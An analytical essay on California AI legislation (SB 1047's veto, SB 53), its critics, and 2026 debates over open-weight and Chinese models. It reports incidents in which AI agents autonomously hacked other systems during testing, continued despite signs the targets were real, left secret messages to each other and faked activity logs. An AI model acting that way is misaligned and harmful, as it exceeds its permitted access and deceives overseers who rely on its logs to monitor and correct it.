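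In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier suspects that Anthropic had commercial reasons to hint at frightening powers. But he also writes that "the truth is scary", because AI systems in general, including open-source ones, are getting very good at finding and exploiting flaws. He reports that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. That makes the danger look more real, but it also suggests that SB 1047 would have missed some of it, because the bill covered only the most expensive models.

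### Would SB 1047 have covered them?

None of the known break-ins was a critical harm, since nobody has reported deaths or anything close to $500 million in damage. California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't even meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the narrower law that followed the veto (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

But the incidents do resemble criminal conduct by a model acting with little human oversight, which was one item on SB 1047's list. In 2024 this item sounded the most like science fiction. By the summer of 2026, several developers had reported roughly this kind of conduct, though without the mass casualties or enormous damage that the definition also required.

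Some of the bill's duties would have applied while a model was still in testing. Developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began, according to an official California State Assembly summary. The companies involved probably trained their models above both thresholds, so they would already have had protocols in place. The pre-release assessment would not yet have been due, because the final text exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation.

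It is less clear that the protocol would have helped. Its security rules were mainly meant to protect the model from outsiders, but the danger in these incidents came from the model itself. The bill required reports only of safety incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An autonomous break-in at another company might have qualified, though lawyers would certainly have disputed this. A fine would not have required a critical harm, because the penalty clause also covered violations that caused bodily harm, harm to property or theft. The state would still have had to show that the company had violated the bill and that the violation had led to such harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

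### How the sceptics read the incidents

Miers (2026) looked into the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in a social media thread on September 13. She attributes most or all of them to engineers who moved too fast and misconfigured their tests, which she calls "amateur hour". She compares the cases to a robot dog nudging a door that was already open and walking in. She rejects talk of "rogue AI" but considers it significant that AI can now find flaws and chain them together faster than any human hacker, making easy targets of weaknesses that companies once considered low priority.

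Her explanation fits Anthropic's account of the misconfiguration but leaves out Anthropic's other finding, that the models carried on despite signs that the targets were real. It also supports the case against regulation less than it seems to. If leading developers make basic mistakes while testing powerful hacking tools, that is a fairly good argument for requiring them to take reasonable care.

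The next day, Techdirt writer Karl Bode published *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* on his own site (Bode, 2026). The article responds to a wave of news coverage that began when an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears of extinction. Bode calls the prospect of software wiping out humanity "completely unsubstantiated" and says the researchers were frightened when hacking software did what its makers had programmed it to do. He says the real problems are unethical companies and regulators that no longer function. Like Masnick, he thinks fear of the technology distracts people from failures in society.

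Bode mainly attacks the idea that software is about to become conscious and kill everyone. SB 1047 didn't rest on that idea, and a program doesn't have to be conscious to break into a server. He concedes much about the dangers the bill did name. He says bad actors "certainly will" put these tools to villainous use, citing new bioweapons and an attack on an energy grid. Both would have been critical harms under the bill if the damage had been large enough. He also accepts that automated hacking has turned "a frightening new corner" in scale and speed.

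His article is also evidence against Weiss-Blatt's claim that the panic had peaked, since alarm about AI, warranted or not, was front-page news again in September 2026. Her ridicule of the lowest thresholds looks more justified. Llama 2 has been freely available since 2023 without causing any known catastrophe, and a rule that kept it private would have considerably hampered researchers and small companies for little apparent benefit.

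There is no known comment by Masnick on the break-ins, though he may have made one. The break-ins make his phrase "fairy tales" look wrong about cyberattacks, since models have now carried out, without permission, small-scale versions of what the bill's authors feared. They provide little evidence about biological weapons and don't establish that AI threatens human survival. His doubt about bureaucracy has held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted written safety frameworks years before these incidents, but these didn't stop their models from getting out. SB 1047 would have added outside audits and a legal duty of care, but an auditor who checked a company against its own protocol could easily have missed a test machine with an internet connection.

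## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and did the fight return as Masnick predicted?

Newsom did not cite harm to open-source AI as a reason for the veto. A new version of the bill arrived within a year, as Masnick had predicted, but it was much milder than SB 1047, and Newsom signed it.

### The veto message

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected first that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

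Masnick replied in his Techdirt post, "I… don't think that was the main problem of the bill, dude." He thought Newsom was trying to "PR his way through the decision" and should have called SB 1047 a bad bill that targeted the wrong things and ignored how innovation works. His complaint overlaps with Newsom's more than he allows, since a bill that covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones does target the wrong things.

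Newsom's second objection was that the bill's standards didn't depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for basic tasks. He also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed and that were based on evidence about what AI systems can do. Masnick quoted the passage on use and adaptability and said the argument there "did make more sense". He endorsed adaptability but didn't comment on regulating AI by its use.

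Much of the rest of the message contradicts Masnick. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve". He also said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Masnick, who thought some of the AI bills Newsom had signed were "absolutely terrible", saw all this as an effort to sound tough. He didn't address Newsom's arguments, even though Newsom took seriously the dangers that Masnick called fairy tales.

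Newsom's reasoning could also justify much broader regulation than SB 1047. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to regulate them too. If use is what matters, the state could regulate every hospital or bank that relies on AI. Either approach could burden startups that adapt open-weight models, which the bill's thresholds had exempted. Newsom didn't propose such rules in his veto message, but someone with Masnick's views had good reason to distrust the argument.

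The veto may well have spared open-source developers some trouble, but Newsom didn't give that as a reason. He never mentions open source, open weights or fine-tuning. He comes closest when he warns against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Opponents of the bill still celebrated. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, announced "We won!" and said open source had come close to a major blow.

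There is no evidence that Techdirt influenced him either. Miers's main points, about liability for other people's changes and the vagueness of the reasonable care standard, don't appear in his veto message. According to Masnick, Newsom had been signaling a veto for months, and Miers's article came out ten days before the veto. Eight members of Congress from California had put more visible pressure on him in August, with a letter that called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Pho wrote in Mission Local that "Newsom listened". Newsom's call for evidence resembles the members', though that doesn't prove the letter changed his mind.

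### SB 53, the milder successor

Masnick ended his post by predicting "a new version of 1047 next year (along with other terrible bills)" and a repeat of the fight. The warning of "something worse" appears only in the headline.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its leaders. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for a new bill, SB 53. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

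| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and follow a safety protocol | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Liability | Damages, and penalties tied to the cost of training compute | Penalties of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
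| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controlled | Not required |
| Derivative models | The original developer's duties extended to them | No separate category |

The new law, SB 53, dropped the duty of reasonable care. According to the committee's analysis, it sets no particular standard for a developer's plan and only requires the developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

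SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, because it sets no minimum training cost. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations, which is what Miers had feared under SB 1047. But a company below the $500 million revenue cutoff need only report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

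Newsom's first two objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. The law still selects models by size, adds a test of company size, and applies regardless of where a system is used. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. This supports Masnick's suspicion that the "false sense of security" was not the main problem. But Newsom may have been consistent, since a crude threshold does much less damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure.

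### What SB 53 means for open-weight developers

Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53, because the definition includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying". A company like Meta would therefore have to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it released a large open-weight model. It would not have to withhold the model if the results were worrying, unless it had committed to do so in its own plan. The law's security provision refers only to "unreleased" weights, so it doesn't conflict with open release the way SB 1047's rule against unsafe modifications did.

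SB 53 also does not require the original developer to prevent other people's versions of its model from causing harm. Victims could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, but SB 53 omits the special liability at the center of Miers's argument, so it gives large companies very little reason to restrict access to their models.

The law is less clear about people who fine-tune these models. Its compute count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Taken literally, that might mean a startup that spends $50,000 adapting a model above the threshold has trained a frontier model itself. The definition of a "frontier developer" suggests otherwise, because it depends on how much computing power that person has used. Even on the stricter reading, a small startup would have only the limited duties described above.

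### Was it something worse?

By Masnick's standards, SB 53 was almost certainly better than SB 1047. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praised SB 53 for leaving room for experimentation. The fight was also smaller. The Senate passed an earlier version 37–0, and Anthropic supported the bill, though the Chamber of Progress opposed it, as it had SB 1047.

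Masnick correctly predicted that a new version of SB 1047 would follow, but he was wrong that it would be worse, at least in the case of SB 53. Predicting a new version wasn't bold, because Newsom had promised in his veto message to work with the legislature on new rules. Masnick's prediction of "other terrible bills" is too vague to test. A search found no Techdirt article on SB 53, though one may exist.

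Other laws followed. New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, the San Francisco Public Press reported that New York lawmakers had largely kept stiff fines and included models derived from the most advanced ones. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. In September 2026 California returned to AI auditing, which it had dropped from SB 53, with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405.

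### Wiener's case after the OpenAI hack

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents reopened the argument over the veto. In September 2026 Wiener told Mission Local that events had proved the bill's supporters right. He believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. State officials had concluded that SB 53, by contrast, didn't even require OpenAI to report it.

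The reason is that SB 53 counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. Another category requires an actual catastrophe. The committee's analysis lists the requirement of actual harm among the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents, which supports Wiener's complaint that the compromise created the gap.

A fourth category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The research nonprofit METR found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds fairly close to that description. The law exempts tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the exemption may not apply.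 The state's conclusion is open to dispute because it depends on a judgment about whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the hack is also disputable, but his argument about audits is stronger. METR could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it to. Its investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, covered just 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by then, and OpenAI couldn't have declined them. An audit might not have prevented the hack, but it could have given the public more information about the company's own failures.

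Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. Newsom's office replied that the legislature had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna preferred federal regulation. OpenAI, which had also opposed SB 1047, now wanted California to strengthen SB 53.

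### Masnick and the Chinese models

In July 2026 the fight over open models reached Washington, and this time Masnick wrote about it at length. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on July 20 that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models. Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and barring American cloud companies from doing business with the models' developers, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. The chipmaker Nvidia organized an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign it.

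Masnick sided with the letter on July 29 in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that became part of the internet's basic infrastructure. He expects organizations to use closed frontier models for the hardest work and open ones for much of the rest. He argues that if the United States restricts open models, developers elsewhere will build that infrastructure on other countries' technology.

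The comparison is good on economics but weaker on security. Masnick argues that openness has historically led people to fix flaws faster, which is true of much open-source software. But nobody can read a file of weights the way programmers can read and repair Linux's code. Many of the feared harms also don't come from flaws in the model. If a model can help someone make a virus, the weakness is in people's defenses against disease, and studying the model won't fix those.

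Masnick also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The administration had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 this way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it theft. Masnick considers it a form of learning, much like reading, and finds the complaint hypocritical because the leading labs trained their own models on other people's work. Anthropic had paid authors a large settlement over pirated books. He also doubts the accusation, since several people told him Fable 5 had not been available long enough for that. Anthropic's past conduct is open to criticism, but it doesn't settle whether large-scale distillation is acceptable. Masnick doesn't discuss the terms customers accept when they use a company's model, an important difference from reading a book.

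His main target is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had set out the company's position in a statement that week. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would protect AI companies from competition, he wrote, but wouldn't stop criminals. He proposed three other measures:

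- tighter controls on the sale of powerful chips to China;
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Masnick replies that the second measure "adds nothing on safety" if the third is in place, and would only hobble cheaper rivals. This overlooks Amodei's stated reason for it. He most fears that an authoritarian government will gain military superiority through AI, and he thinks distillation helps China get around its shortage of chips. Safety tests wouldn't address that. But Masnick is right that a crackdown would help Anthropic commercially, whatever its purpose.

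He calls safety testing "obviously important" but, still distrustful of bureaucracy, warns that a legal mandate can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He doesn't mention that Amodei spoke favorably of proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. SB 1047's thresholds would have similarly protected small developers.

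Masnick's outlook had hardly changed since 2024. He still thought the United States should let a technology develop and deal with misuse as it arises, and he still feared that regulation would leave a few giant companies in control. But in 2024 he had mentioned the danger to open-source AI in only one sentence and attributed the concern to other critics. Now he defended open-source AI himself. The threat was also more direct than anything in SB 1047, because federal officials were discussing whether to shut certain open models out of the American market. He conceded that there might be "some truth" in Anthropic's warnings, which he had not said of the fears behind SB 1047.

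The administration had already begun to retreat when he wrote. On July 24, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration was defending open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of distillation. The administration's AI framework then left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

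Pressure for narrower limits continued in November, when the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs agree with Masnick that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative, and their first group of recommendations is about building one. But Masnick thinks users who run Chinese models themselves can correct any political influence in them, while the chairs warn that ordinary tests may not detect how such models differ.
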